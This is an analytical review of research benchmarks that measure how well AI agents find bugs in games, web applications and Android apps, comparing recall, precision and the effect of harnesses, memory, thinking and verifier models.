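| Also documents and source code | 31 (25%) | 43 (35%) | 51 (41%) | 60 (48%) |

Larger step budgets helped throughout, as one would expect if the size of the search is an obstacle, but the gains shrank quickly. With documents and code, the agent found 31 bugs with 50 steps per game, while going from 200 steps to 500 added only nine, or about seven per doubling of the budget. If every further doubling also added seven, the agent would need more than 250,000 steps per game to find the remaining 64. The trend might not continue, but it suggests that running the same agent for longer is an inefficient way to find the rest.

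With the documents and code, the agent found 16 more bugs in 500 steps than it did without them. They helped about as much as a fivefold increase in steps, since the agent found 43 bugs in 100 steps with them and 44 in 500 steps without them. For each of the other nine models in thinking mode, recall after 100 steps with the documents and code was also within three percentage points of recall after 500 steps without them.

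It isn't clear whether the extra information helped more with the search or with recognising bugs. With the source code, the agent can also find a bug by reading. In CASTLE, it could notice that the code accepts two fragments where the design requires three, and then play only to confirm it. That would be closer to code review than to trying out a finished program. Runs with the design documents but without the code would have helped separate these effects, and would also have shown how well agents test software whose code they can't see.

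Jiang and colleagues also broke down the results by difficulty for Claude Opus 4.6 with documents and code. Of the easy bugs the agent found, it found most within 300 steps. Recall on medium bugs followed a similar but lower curve, reaching about 30% at 500 steps. Recall on hard bugs depended most on the step budget and was still rising at 500 steps. The model's overall recall in this mode was 38% without thinking and 48% with it. Both figures are higher than the recall on medium bugs, the most common kind in the benchmark, so the easy bugs presumably pulled the average up.

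The order of the curves is some evidence that the difficulty labels reflect real difficulty, despite the inconsistencies in CASTLE. The late rise for hard bugs has at least two possible explanations. The agent may need hundreds of steps to reach the situations where these bugs appear, or it may encounter them early and need several chances to notice them. A larger budget would help in both cases, so we can't tell from the curves which explanation is right.

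Another experiment removed parts of the agent's memory. With no memory, the agent kept returning to states it had already tested, and recall soon stopped rising. With only memory from the current session, it avoided these loops but repeated its earlier exploration in each new session. With only notes from earlier sessions, it started better but then fell back into loops. The agent with both kinds of memory did best at every budget.

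This experiment is probably the paper's most informative one about why agents miss bugs, because it changes only the model's record of past steps. It suggests that agents can use much of their budget repeating themselves, the same failure that Yao and colleagues saw when they introduced *ReAct*. Better notes might therefore raise the 48% further.

### Thinking and model size

Jiang and colleagues tested seven models with and without thinking. The figures below are for 500 steps with documents and source code. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

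| Model | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 (38%) | 60 (48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40 (32%) | 46 (37%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26 (21%) | 35 (28%) |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 30 (24%) | 51 (41%) |
| Qwen3 235B | 23 (19%) | 44 (35%) |
| Qwen3 32B | 19 (15%) | 42 (34%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 (10%) | 30 (24%) |

Thinking helped every model find more bugs, from six more for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23 more for Qwen3 32B. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reasoning improves bug discovery more efficiently than using a larger model. Their evidence is that Qwen3 32B with thinking found 34% of the bugs, while Qwen3 235B without thinking found 19% and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B found 15%.

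That comparison is flawed because the models differ in both size and use of thinking, and Llama also comes from a different developer. Qwen3 235B with thinking scored 35%, slightly more than the 32B model with thinking.

The table allows a better comparison, which largely supports the conclusion. Going from 32B to 235B added four bugs without thinking and two with it, differences small enough to be chance. Turning on thinking added 23 bugs for the 32B model and 21 for the 235B model. Even the 8B model with thinking found more bugs than the 235B model without it. Size mattered more between the smaller models: going from 8B to 32B added 12 bugs with thinking on.

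There are two reasons not to read too much into this. First, Qwen3 235B uses only about 22 billion of its parameters at a time, while Qwen3 32B uses all of its parameters, so the larger model does less computation per word. Second, the step budget counts commands in the game but not the text the model writes between them, so a model with thinking can do much more work at each step. A company that pays for that text would want to know which option finds more bugs for the same money.

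Comparisons between developers are also complicated by whether each model used thinking. The results include GPT-5.2 only without thinking, and it found 23% of the bugs. OpenAI's older o3, which reasons before answering, found 35%. This difference doesn't show that OpenAI's models became worse at testing.

### What could explain the missed bugs

Even with the specification and the code, the best agent missed 64 of the 124 bugs. Jiang and colleagues infer that a lack of information is not the main problem. This seems plausible, but an agent with a long specification in its context won't necessarily check each rule against the game, so it may not have used the information it had.

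Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that models make reasoning errors that accumulate over long sessions, and lose track of the game's state. The memory experiment supports part of this, since an agent with a better record of its past steps found more bugs. The benefit of thinking also fits. Neither result shows how often an agent misjudged a bug on the screen rather than never triggering it. The trajectories could show which happened for each of the 64 missed bugs, but they don't report such an analysis.

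Their other explanation is that models lack the systematic habits of experienced testers because they have had so little training in quality assurance. They didn't measure this, which would require training a model on testing tasks and comparing it with the original. They also didn't have human testers play the games with the same budgets, so the experiments don't show how far the agents fall short of people. The engineers in the study only checked reports, using the specification.

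Jiang and colleagues report recall but not precision, so it is also unclear how many false reports the agents filed. The confidence threshold should limit the number, and results from the builder's testing agent allow a rough estimate. About a third of that agent's candidate reports were valid, and some of the others may have been duplicates. If the best agent was equally accurate, it filed about 120 unsuccessful reports, or four per game, in addition to the 60 that identified bugs. A person could check that many without much trouble, which supports prioritizing recall, at least for games this small.

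Some of those unsuccessful reports might describe real bugs that the testing agent had missed. In *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026), a judge with access to the game's source code checks every report that doesn't match the answer key and counts confirmed bugs separately. A similar check in *GBQA* would show whether strong agents find bugs that aren't on its list.

All the models in these results date from early 2026 or before, and are now several generations old. Newer ones may well do better.

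In an earlier version of the public *GBQA* code repository, Jiang and colleagues described the project as a framework for testing agents on interactive games. In a later version, they present it as a way to run agents on real software releases from GitHub, a site where developers share code, and use a game called Dark Castle as the example.

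## Planted bugs with clean controls, in a 3D game and in web applications

Researchers who plant bugs in a working program can also run agents on the original version, to see whether the agents report bugs there too. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting*, which Ayush Maniar and Eryk Banatt of Riot Games published in November 2026, describes a benchmark of this kind called BugGym. It has 48 pairs of quests in a 3D role-playing game, and its results cover much newer models than Jiang and colleagues tested.

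### An agent that plays through quests

In the game, Dogwood, the player explores a fantasy world, talks to characters, collects items and fights turn-based battles. Dogwood is unpublished, so models can't have learned how to complete it from online walkthroughs. Maniar and Banatt built an agent called Buddy from an ordinary language model, an existing general-purpose harness and a set of tools for playing the game.

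Most of these tools are high-level commands. If Buddy issues the command to talk to a blacksmith, the game finds the blacksmith, walks the player over and opens the conversation. Buddy then receives structured data, such as what the blacksmith said, where the player is now and whether the command succeeded. It can also request a screenshot or write a short program that combines several commands, for example to search a list of places for a particular enemy.

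Buddy plays fairly well. In 14 recorded attempts with various models, it reached every quest milestone 12 times, although the player won every battle instantly in these runs. It can also play in different styles. When prompted to avoid needless conflict, it ended the game through diplomacy instead of confronting the Goblin King. This variety might expose bugs off the most obvious route.

Once Buddy has completed a quest, a coding agent can convert the record into a script that replays the solution without a language model. One such script completes the game in 7.6 minutes, so developers can rerun it after each change. It would catch a change that makes the quest impossible, but would miss bugs outside its fixed route.

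BugGym builds on earlier work with a game-testing agent called TITAN, which found four previously unknown bugs in online role-playing games, according to *Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (2025). Each of BugGym's 48 quest families has a clean version and a version with one planted bug, so each model plays 96 trials. The planted bugs fall into seven types:

| Type | Example of the problem |
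|---|---|
| Interference between quests | One quest overwrites dialogue that another quest needs |
| Irreversible actions | The player can destroy an item that the quest requires |
| Placement | Something the player must reach is behind an impassable wall |
| Wrong directions | The quest's instructions don't match the actual task |
| Balance | A key item drops 0.5% of the time instead of 50% |
| Visual errors | An object floats in the air |
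| Too much information | The quest log gives away a twist |

At the start of a trial, the agent learns who gives the quest and where to begin. It must complete the quest and report any problems it observes, without access to the game's source code. To file a report, it calls a tool with three fields: what it expected, what it observed, and whether the problem blocks further play. The tool adds the player's position, the state of the quest and the latest screenshot. Because the agent must state what it expected, a reader can see whether it misunderstood the quest or misread the result.

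A report marked as blocking ends the trial, so an agent that gives up too early can't find anything else. In ordinary play, Buddy usually tries to get around an obstacle first. In one run it got stuck between a cart and a rock and freed itself after several attempts.

### How the four models did

The judge is GPT-6.1 Sol, which can read the list of planted bugs, the game's source code and the full record of the trial. A report counts as correct if it describes a planted bug or a real bug that nobody planted. Only planted bugs count toward recall, because nobody knows how many others the game contains.

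| Model | Reports | Planted bugs found | Precision, crediting unplanned bugs | Different unplanned bugs | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 21 (43.8%) | 91.7% | 3 | 3 (8.3%) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 26 (54.2%) | 95.9% | 10 | 2 (2.7%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 31 (64.6%) | 98.5% | 11 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 31 (64.6%) | 89.3% | 10 | 6 (10.7%) |

Sol and Astra also each filed one report that the judge could not settle. No model found more planted bugs than Astra, and the judge considered none of its reports false, so its high recall didn't come from reporting everything that looked odd. A single model may still face a trade-off between false alarms and missed bugs, but here the differences between models were larger.

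Precision depends heavily on whether reports of unplanned bugs count as correct. Just 31 of Astra's 67 reports describe planted bugs, so its precision would be 46% if only those counted. Luna would then have the highest precision of the four, at 58%, mainly because it found so few unplanned bugs. Another 35 of Astra's reports describe unplanned bugs, but only 11 different ones, because the same bug can turn up in many trials. Its precision would still be 98% if each bug counted once. Planted bugs can also help researchers estimate how many unplanned ones a tester missed, if both kinds are equally easy to find.

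The clean quests have no planted bugs, but they may have others. Maniar and Banatt pool the results from the clean and bugged versions, so we can't tell whether false reports were more common in the clean ones. There were few false reports in any case, and even Argon filed only six in 96 trials.

These figures depend on the judge, which is also one of the models in the table. It probably makes few mistakes about planted bugs, because it has descriptions of them. Its verdicts on unplanned bugs depend more on its own reading of the code, and it might accept too many reports that resemble its own. Three of the four models, including the judge, come from OpenAI. Maniar and Banatt don't report how often the judge's verdicts match human verdicts.

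### What makes the task easier than free exploration

BugGym sends the agent to the affected quest, and for many of the planted bugs, trying to complete the quest will bring the agent to the problem. If a required object is behind a wall, for example, an agent that follows its instructions will look for it. An agent with the whole game to explore might spend its time elsewhere. Finding some bugs still takes initiative, because they involve actions such as destroying a quest item, which an agent that plays sensibly has no reason to do.

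The high-level commands help too. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can carry out tests that take many actions to set up. The agents were given instructions for 61 tests in ten applications, seven of them games, so they didn't have to discover anything. With GPT-6 Astra, two agents using screenshots, a mouse and a keyboard completed 0% and 3.8% of trials from the opening screen. Both completed 14.2% when they started from a saved state written by another agent. Success rose to 30.6% when code also carried out the action under test. Buddy would probably find fewer bugs in the same time if it had to work from the screen alone.

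As in *GBQA*, the commands hide some bugs, such as a broken button that the agent never has to click. Buddy also has to request a screenshot to see that an object is floating, and it mostly does this when it gets stuck. Maniar and Banatt don't give results for each type of bug, which would show how much this matters.

They also classify 11 of the 48 planted bugs as design concerns, which involve communication, balance or presentation. The other 37 are functional bugs, which break the game's mechanics, progress or state. A quest log that gives away a twist may be what its designer intended, so it is less clearly a bug than a quest that nobody can complete. The 31 bugs that Astra found could include all of the design concerns or none of them, so it found between 20 and 31 of the functional bugs, or 54% to 84%.

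The four models also ran under different conditions. Astra and Argon had 45 minutes per trial, while Luna and Sol had 30 minutes but a higher reasoning setting. Astra and Argon found the most bugs, but we can't tell how much the extra time contributed. Comparing Astra with Argon, or Luna with Sol, avoids this problem.

The difference between 64.6% and the 48% that Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in *GBQA* therefore doesn't measure progress, because the games, the origin of the bugs and the task changed along with the newer models. Some of these changes make BugGym harder, since the best agent in *GBQA* could read the source code and Buddy couldn't. Measuring progress would require running old and new models on the same benchmark in the same harness.

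### Websites, and thinking of what to check

Agents that test a website also need to decide what to try. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) examines this decision separately from the testing. The benchmark contains 100 web applications, including shops, booking systems and project-management tools.

Lovable, an AI service that builds websites from written descriptions, made the applications, and the bugs are its own mistakes. For each application, people wrote a checklist of correct behaviour and tested every item. If fewer than three items failed, they asked Lovable for more features or revised the description until at least three did. The finished checklists contain 1,750 items, of which 448 fail. The other 1,302 are controls, and an agent that marks one as failing has raised a false alarm.

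The checklists cover four dimensions of quality. The last column shows the share of items that the agents came up with on their own, from the lowest-scoring model to the highest.

| Dimension | Example of correct behaviour | Items | Failing | Share agents thought of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | A search returns results | 854 | 201 | 76–83% |
| Constraint | Two people can't book the same room for overlapping times | 398 | 128 | 40–54% |
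| Interaction | A message confirms a new booking | 247 | 71 | 36–50% |
| Content | Pictures on a page about iPhones show iPhones | 251 | 48 | 36–61% |

One agent is given the description Lovable built the application from and writes its own checklist without opening the site. A second agent tries each item in a browser and marks it as pass or fail. A judge then matches the first agent's items to those on the human checklist.

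Kong and colleagues tested ten models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had an average F1 of 26.4%, with a recall of 33.3% and a precision of 25.8%. Most models found fewer than a quarter of the bugs, so missed bugs were the most common failure. One major cause was that the agents never came up with the relevant check. They listed most of the functions stated in the description, but often left out rules that were only implied. In the shop with the discount, an agent might never check what happens when the customer removes the mug.

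Kong and colleagues tested this explanation by giving four of the models the human checklist as a test basis. GPT-5.1's recall rose from 33% to 63%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest F1, which rose from 21.9% to 49.2%. With the checklist, Sonnet did much better on constraints (66.7%) than on functionality (34.5%). Models seem to have trouble thinking of a problem like a double booking themselves, but recognise it easily when they know to look for it.

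Even with the checklist, GPT-5.1 missed more than a third of the bugs. Agents tended to pass an item unless they saw clear evidence against it, and they raised false alarms by mistaking slow loading for a bug. If GPT-5.1 had judged its own items as well as the supplied ones, and had been equally likely to list buggy and working behaviour, its original recall would have been about 0.63 × 0.63 = 40%. Its actual recall was 33%, which suggests that its own checks were less precise or that it was more likely to leave out broken behaviour.

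The scoring checks which items an agent marks as failing, but not why, so an agent can get credit for finding a real bug when it has only noticed a slow page. It also ignores reports about anything outside the human checklist, even if they describe real bugs.

### Bug-free websites as controls

The models in *WebTestBench* are now fairly old. *Framework and Benchmark for Code-Driven Agentic Testing in Web Development* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer ones on 102 web applications built by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. People or other agents had found 190 bugs in these applications, though 23 of the applications have no known bugs. The agents under test controlled the browser by writing code and had a document explaining each application's features and how to operate it.

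The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 42.6 out of 100 on a recall measure averaged across applications. In a separate comparison, removing the document lowered the model's score from 40.6 to 27.2. This is consistent with the result from the human checklists, but the document also explains how to operate the application, so it may have helped the model do more than decide what to check.

The recall measure gives full marks for a bug-free application if the agent reports nothing. An agent that never reported anything would therefore score about 22.5, more than GPT-5.4's 17.6. Opus 4.7 didn't get its score by reporting nothing, since Hong and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that it rejected 12 of the 23 bug-free applications. That is a far worse record on clean software than BugGym's results suggest for the newer Astra.

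Some of these false alarms come from requirements that the agents invented. In a bug-free gardening shop, one agent complained that the cart still showed seven items on the order confirmation page. The documentation didn't say the cart should be empty by then. After one more click, the agent saw that the cart was empty, but it kept the complaint in its report.

Agents can also explain away real bugs. On a page with a countdown timer, each digit position showed two overlapping digits. The agent decided it had caught the timer mid-animation and approved the page. More exploration would not have helped, because the agent had already seen the bug.

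### Turning written requirements into exact checks

In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to make this kind of judgement more reliable. To show how unstable a model's impression of a page can be, they first gave five models the same screenshot ten times each and asked whether the shopping cart contained only one item. The models gave seven distinct answers.

Their system, WebTestPilot, has a language model write the checks as short programs. It starts from a written requirement and splits it into steps, each with a condition, an action and an expectation. It turns the condition into a precondition *P*, which should hold before the action, and the expectation into a postcondition *Q*, which should hold afterwards. If an action takes the application from state *s* to state *s′*, a successful step satisfies:

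*P*(*s*) ⇒ *Q*(*s′*)

If the precondition holds before the action, the postcondition must hold after it. WebTestPilot reports a bug when one of its checks fails.

WebTestPilot also infers expectations that the requirement leaves out. Suppose the basket contains a $40 lamp, and the requirement says to add a $20 mug and check that the mug is in the basket. A literal check would only look for the mug. WebTestPilot can also check that the lamp is still there, that its price and quantity haven't changed, and that the subtotal before any discount has risen by the right amount:

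new subtotal = old subtotal + price × quantity = $40 + $20 × 1 = $60

To do this, it needs the old basket, the product page and the new basket. It records every page it visits, recognises when it has returned to one, and extracts details when a check needs them. PinATA, the earlier system Teoh and colleagues compare it with, carries forward a prose summary. If the summary leaves out a price, PinATA can't recover it later.

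Teoh and colleagues built their benchmark on four widely used open-source applications: BookStack for documentation, Indico for events, InvoiceNinja for invoices and PrestaShop for online shops. They wrote 100 test requirements, based largely on the applications' user guides, and injected one bug for each requirement.

To make its bugs realistic, the benchmark bases them on a 10% sample of 2,043 closed bug reports from the applications' GitHub pages, grouped by type. It leaves out crashes and purely cosmetic problems and includes four kinds of bugs: missing interface elements, inconsistent data, actions that do nothing, and links that lead to the wrong page. Small JavaScript programs inject these bugs into the application during the test.

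WebTestPilot had 96% recall and 96% precision, compared with 69% and 26% for PinATA. Teoh and colleagues also recreated 23 real bugs from GitHub reports. WebTestPilot detected 22 of them and PinATA detected 15. The team analyzed seven of PinATA's eight misses and attributed four to its checking agent misreporting what was on a detailed page.

These scores are much higher than those in BugGym, even though WebTestPilot ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. This is probably mainly because each requirement lists the steps to take and what should happen after each one. Following these steps leads the agent to the injected bug, so it hardly has to search. It still has to operate the application correctly and work out the unstated expectations, but the task is closer to carrying out a test plan than to discovering bugs.

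The precision also depends on every test containing a bug. With 100 bugs, 96% recall and precision mean finding 96 bugs and raising about four false alarms. If only five of the 100 tests contained a bug, as might happen with mature software, the system would find about five bugs and might still raise about four false alarms, which would lower its precision to roughly 55%.

WebTestPilot's most common difficulty depends on the model it uses. With the smaller open models that Teoh and colleagues tried, 52% of the errors in the checks involved objects that the model had defined or used incorrectly, such as a cart that was used in a check without being defined. With GPT-4.1, the quality of the requirements mattered more. In one comparison, WebTestPilot completed every test with the original requirements, but only 70% when the researchers either removed a tenth of the sentences or shortened the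 requirements into brief notes, the form many real requirements take.

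## Real app bugs rebuilt for testing: where agents fail

An agent that misses a bug may never have reached the part of the software that contains it, may have reached that part without triggering the bug, or may have triggered the bug but not reported it. The scores in *GBQA* and BugGym don't show how often each of these happens. Two benchmarks that recreate real bugs in Android apps show this more clearly because they are designed around these possibilities.

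### Working around the bug

*GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) introduces GUITestBench, a benchmark built from 26 bugs that people had reported on GitHub for 12 Android apps. A GUI, or graphical user interface, is the buttons, menus and text on a screen. The benchmark has 143 tasks that lead an agent to the bugs without mentioning them.

Some tasks tell the agent to take steps that trigger a bug, while others only give it a goal that is likely to bring it to the bug. In one app that stores cards, tapping the back arrow on a card opened from the search results leads to the home page instead of the results. A direct task tells the agent to search for "Phone", open a particular card, note its ID and return to the results. An exploratory task asks which of the "Phone" cards has a certain type of barcode. The agent has to look at several cards to answer, so it will probably tap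 the back arrow without being told to go back.

To write the exploratory tasks, Gao and colleagues had a language model suggest actions a user might take before and after encountering the bug, then combined these into longer tasks. They ran an agent on each task and kept only those in which it reached the bug. This filtering removes much of the search that makes open-ended testing hard, so low scores on GUITestBench mostly have other causes.

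Gao and colleagues identify two such causes, using the example of a to-do app whose "Clear Completed" command fails to remove finished tasks from the list. An agent may remove the tasks another way, such as by deleting them one by one, and never report that the command is broken. Or it may conclude that its tap missed the button, and record the problem as its own mistake.

Blaming the tap is often reasonable, because agents choose a point on the screen and sometimes miss. Suppose 5% of an agent's taps miss and 1% of buttons are broken. When a tap does nothing, the chance that the button is broken is

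0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 17%

so a slip is the likelier explanation. If a second tap also does nothing, the chance rises to about 80%, and after a third it is about 99%. These figures are invented, and they assume that each miss is independent. An agent that has misjudged where the button is may miss it in the same way every time, so it needs some means of checking where its taps land.

The agents in GUITestBench had instructions to examine each screen as a test engineer would, along with a checklist of warning signs that included an action still having no effect after two or more attempts. Yet in one to-do app, the model GUI-Owl-32B repeated the same swipe three times without reporting anything. In a car-diagnostics app, an option that should open a support page did nothing. GUI-Owl-32B tried it twice and declared the task complete. Another model, MAI-UI-8B, also triggered the bug and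 then declared success.

The agents were also instructed not to interrupt the main task because of a bug, so they were following instructions when they worked around a broken button. Their mistake was not reporting it. A tester with no other task to finish might behave differently.

Neither explanation fits bugs that don't block the agent's task. One app lets the user save a location by entering its coordinates. When the agent enters Liverpool's longitude as −2.97794, the app saves 2.97794, which puts Liverpool in the North Sea. No tap fails and the agent has nothing to work around, so it will only notice the bug if it compares the saved number with the one it typed.

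### One model acts and another checks

The best agent that Gao and colleagues tested on its own was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model that ByteDance trained to operate screens. In a single try, it reported the target bug in 16.73% of the tasks. Given three tries, it reported the bug at least once in 26.95% of the tasks, with an F1 of 33.35%. These figures are shares of tasks, and there are more than five tasks per bug, so an agent that reliably recognises one bug can get credit for it several times. Reports of other real bugs earn no credit.

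Gao and colleagues then built a system, GUITester, that divides the work among four agents:

- A planner breaks the errand into steps and adds small tests, such as typing special characters into a search box.
- An executor carries out the steps on the screen.
- A monitor looks at the screen after each action and decides whether the step is finished, still under way or has failed. It doesn't try to explain a failure, but it stops the executor from working around it.
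- A reflector examines screenshots that show where each tap landed, and decides whether the agent or the app was at fault.

With UI-TARS-1.5-7B as the executor, GUITester scored 47.90% recall and 48.90% F1 over three tries. The figures for each kind of task in the table below appear to come from single tries. Each cell gives recall, then F1.

| System | Direct tasks | Exploratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
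| UI-TARS-1.5-7B alone | 22.9%, 23.9% | 14.3%, 20.4% |
| GUITester with UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 30.6%, 34.4% | 28.0%, 31.2% |
| UI-TARS-72B alone | 16.7%, 26.7% | 10.3%, 16.4% |
| GUITester with UI-TARS-72B | 33.3%, 35.8% | 29.9%, 33.3% |

Both models found the target bug less often on exploratory tasks than on direct ones, while GUITester did almost equally well on both. Gao and colleagues credit the planner's extra tests, which make the executor probe the app instead of waiting to come across a bug. They may be right, but the percentages imply only about 36 direct tasks, so 22.9% is roughly eight of them, and the difference between the two kinds of task could easily be chance.

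GUITester helped much more with bugs triggered by a single action than with bugs that needed a sequence of actions. It raised the recall of UI-TARS-72B from 13.5% to 48.3% on single-action bugs, but only from 9.3% to 17.9% on the others. A monitor that looks at the screen after every action is more likely to detect that a button does nothing than that a file saved five steps ago is missing from its folder.

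The experiment doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement. GUITester's monitor runs on GPT-4o, and its planner and reflector run on Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model from Alibaba. Two stronger models checking a small model's work would probably find more bugs with many other ways of dividing the work. Running UI-TARS in all four roles would have been a fairer test.

The added models also introduce errors. In the property app Zillow, an article took longer to load than the three seconds that GUITester allows, and after a second attempt the system reported a broken link. Waiting longer would avoid this mistake, but it would slow down testing and could hide brief glitches. In the sports app ESPN, GUITester tapped "UFC", arrived at a section on mixed martial arts and reported that the app had gone to the wrong page, even though UFC is a mixed martial arts competition.

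### Reach, trigger and detect

In May 2026, some of the same researchers produced a much larger benchmark, *GUITestScape* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which they later updated with newer models. It contains 508 bugs in 61 Android apps, gathered from public bug reports. About half are display bugs, such as garbled text or overlapping buttons, which are visible in a single screenshot. The others are interaction bugs, in which the app responds wrongly to something the agent does. As in GUITestBench, the 384 tasks send the agent towards the relevant part of the app without describing the bug.

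Real bugs often depend on conditions that are easy to disturb. For example, a search bug may need a list with several entries, and one agent might delete them before the next agent's run. Chen and colleagues therefore put the bugs into 82 scenarios, each specifying the app's data and the phone's settings, which the researchers restore before every run.

Each scenario also has its own test basis for judging what happened, because the same behaviour can be right in one app and wrong in another. Suppose an app returns to its home screen after the user submits a feedback form. That may be a deliberate shortcut, or it may be a bug if the user is supposed to stay on the form. Each entry in the test basis gives a starting condition, an action, and what should be visible afterwards. Chen and colleagues derived the entries from developers' bug reports, but wrote them as rules about correct behaviour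 without naming the bugs.

An automatic evaluator called GUIJudge applies these rules to an agent's trajectory. It first checks whether any screen meets the starting condition, which counts as reaching the bug. It then checks whether the agent took the action that makes the bug appear, which counts as triggering it, and finally whether the agent's report describes what went wrong, which counts as detecting it. GUIJudge agreed closely with human reviewers.

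Chen and colleagues ran each of 13 systems once on each bug. Three were coding agents: Claude Code with two models, and OpenAI's Codex. Six were general-purpose models without a coding agent's harness, and four were GUI agents, which are smaller models, such as UI-TARS, trained to operate screens. The table shows average recall at each stage, and the last column is the third figure divided by the second.

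| Systems | Reached | Triggered | Detected | Detected, as a share of triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 93.72% | 85.72% | 51.36% | 59.9% |
| General models | 85.40% | 75.50% | 36.48% | 48.3% |
| GUI agents | 48.88% | 40.27% | 4.18% | 10.4% |

An agent's final recall is the product of its success rates at the three stages, where each rate counts only the bugs that survived the previous stage. For the coding agents, this is

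0.937 × 0.915 × 0.599 ≈ 51%

The agents triggered 86% of the bugs and recognised 60% of those they triggered. Most of the bugs they missed were therefore ones they had triggered but not recognised.

This is the most direct evidence so far about where agents fail, but it understates the difficulty of the search. The tasks point the agent to the right feature, so a reach rate of 94% doesn't mean the agent would have gone there by itself. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave out deciding what to test. In *WebTestBench*, where agents had to make that decision themselves, they failed to think of about half of the implicit rules that needed checking.

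Triggering also looks easier than it is, because display bugs count as triggered as soon as the agent reaches them. The counts below separate the bug types for Codex, which ran on GPT-6 Astra. We calculated them from the percentages that Chen and colleagues report.

| Type of bug | Bugs | Reached | Triggered | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or garbled content | 92 | 91 | same as reached | 60 |
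| Wrong layout | 172 | 164 | same as reached | 87 |
| Navigation to the wrong place | 61 | 59 | 50 | 37 |
| No response to an action | 75 | 67 | 59 | 44 |
| Wrong result | 108 | 101 | 75 | 49 |

For the display bugs, almost the only problem was recognizing them. Codex reached 43 interaction bugs without triggering them, and triggered another 54 without detecting them. For wrong results, the number was 26 at each step. So for bugs that make an app do the wrong thing, triggering the bug is nearly as large an obstacle as noticing it, even when the agent is given a task that leads to the right feature.

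### Odd layouts and late results

Wrong layouts and wrong results were the hardest bugs to recognise. In 11 of the 13 systems, F1 was lower for wrong layouts than for broken content. In all 13, F1 was lower for wrong results than for wrong navigation.

Garbled text is wrong in nearly any app, but judging a layout requires guessing what the designer intended. In one layout bug, the icons beside two entries on a music app's settings page are noticeably larger than the rest. A person would probably see this at once. An agent looking for a particular setting doesn't need to compare the icons, and many apps use icons of different sizes on purpose.

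Wrong results are hard to detect because the evidence may appear late or in another part of the app. In a stock-market app, the agent changes the language of the news page to Chinese. The language button switches from "EN" to "ZH", but the headlines, menus and articles stay in English. An agent that checks only the button will conclude that the change worked. In another case, an agent starts to install a game, and the app downloads a different one. The agent can notice this only if it opens the list of downloads and remembers which game it chose.

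The game example comes from a comparison of the same models with and without a coding agent's harness. Without one, Claude Opus 5.5 started the installation and assumed that it had succeeded. Running in Claude Code led both Opus and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to check the download list. Opus noticed that the list showed the wrong game, but DeepSeek took the unrelated download as proof that the installation had worked.

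Some of the benefit came from avoiding false alarms. On its own, Opus 5.5 reported a page that was still loading as a display bug, while in Claude Code it waited, looked again and found the page was fine. In another trial without Claude Code, it opened the wrong post and blamed the app. In Claude Code, it tried again, reached the right post and withdrew its suspicion. Wrongly blaming the app is the opposite of the self-blame that Gao and colleagues describe, so a tester can't correct for it simply by trusting the app less.

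| Model | Recall alone | Recall in a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.44% | 57.02% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.27% | 54.53% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.99% | 42.52% |

These comparisons change the harness but not the model, so they are better evidence than GUITester that extra checking helps. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 had the highest reported recall, but its lead over Codex may be an error. Averaging its recall on the five bug types, weighted by the number of bugs of each type, gives about 54.5%, the same as Codex. The same calculation reproduces Claude Code's published reach and trigger rates and Codex's published recall.

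More attempts help less when an agent triggers bugs but doesn't recognize them. With three tries instead of one, the GUI agent GUI-Owl-1.5-32B triggered about 40% of the bugs instead of 26%, but its recall only rose from 3.94% to 4.25%. Running this agent more often would mostly trigger more bugs that it fails to notice.

### Adding separate verifiers

If agents trigger bugs but don't recognise them, a second program that checks for bugs ought to help. Chen and colleagues tested this by adding GUIJudge's verifiers, the parts that recognise bugs, to three agents. One verifier examines each screen for display bugs. The other compares the screens before and after an action and decides whether the app responded correctly. The agents still chose their own actions, and none of the models was trained further.

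| Agent | Recall alone | Recall with verifiers |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.48% | 57.02% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.42% | 61.27% |
| Seed-1.8 | 40.55% | 70.97% |

Seed-1.8, another ByteDance model, found more bugs with the verifiers than any of the coding agents did. Its F1 score, which penalizes false alarms as well as missed bugs, rose from 51.05% to 79.48%, so the verifiers weren't just flagging everything.

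A written specification can't explain the gain, because the verifiers in this experiment didn't have the test basis. According to Chen and colleagues, they received only the task, what was on the screen and the history of actions. When they judge an agent's trajectory as part of GUIJudge, they do have the test basis, which is a large advantage, as the human checklists in *WebTestBench* showed.

The division of labour isn't the only remaining explanation, because the verifiers may well have been better at recognising bugs than the agents they assisted. GUIJudge runs on Claude Opus 4.6 by default, though Chen and colleagues don't specify the model for this experiment. If they used something similar, it was far more capable than a model with 7 billion parameters, and the rise from 7.48% to 57.02% mostly shows that a strong model recognises more bugs than a weak one. The results for Gemini 3.1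 Pro and Seed-1.8 are more informative, because those models are less obviously weaker than the verifiers.

The verifiers' prompts also describe the benchmark's five types of bug in detail, which helps guide what the model looks for. The display verifier receives a structured summary of the page along with the picture, and can use it to compare the sizes and positions of icons. The interaction verifier receives data on whether each tap hit its target. This largely settles whether the agent or the app is at fault, which an agent that sees only a screenshot has to guess.

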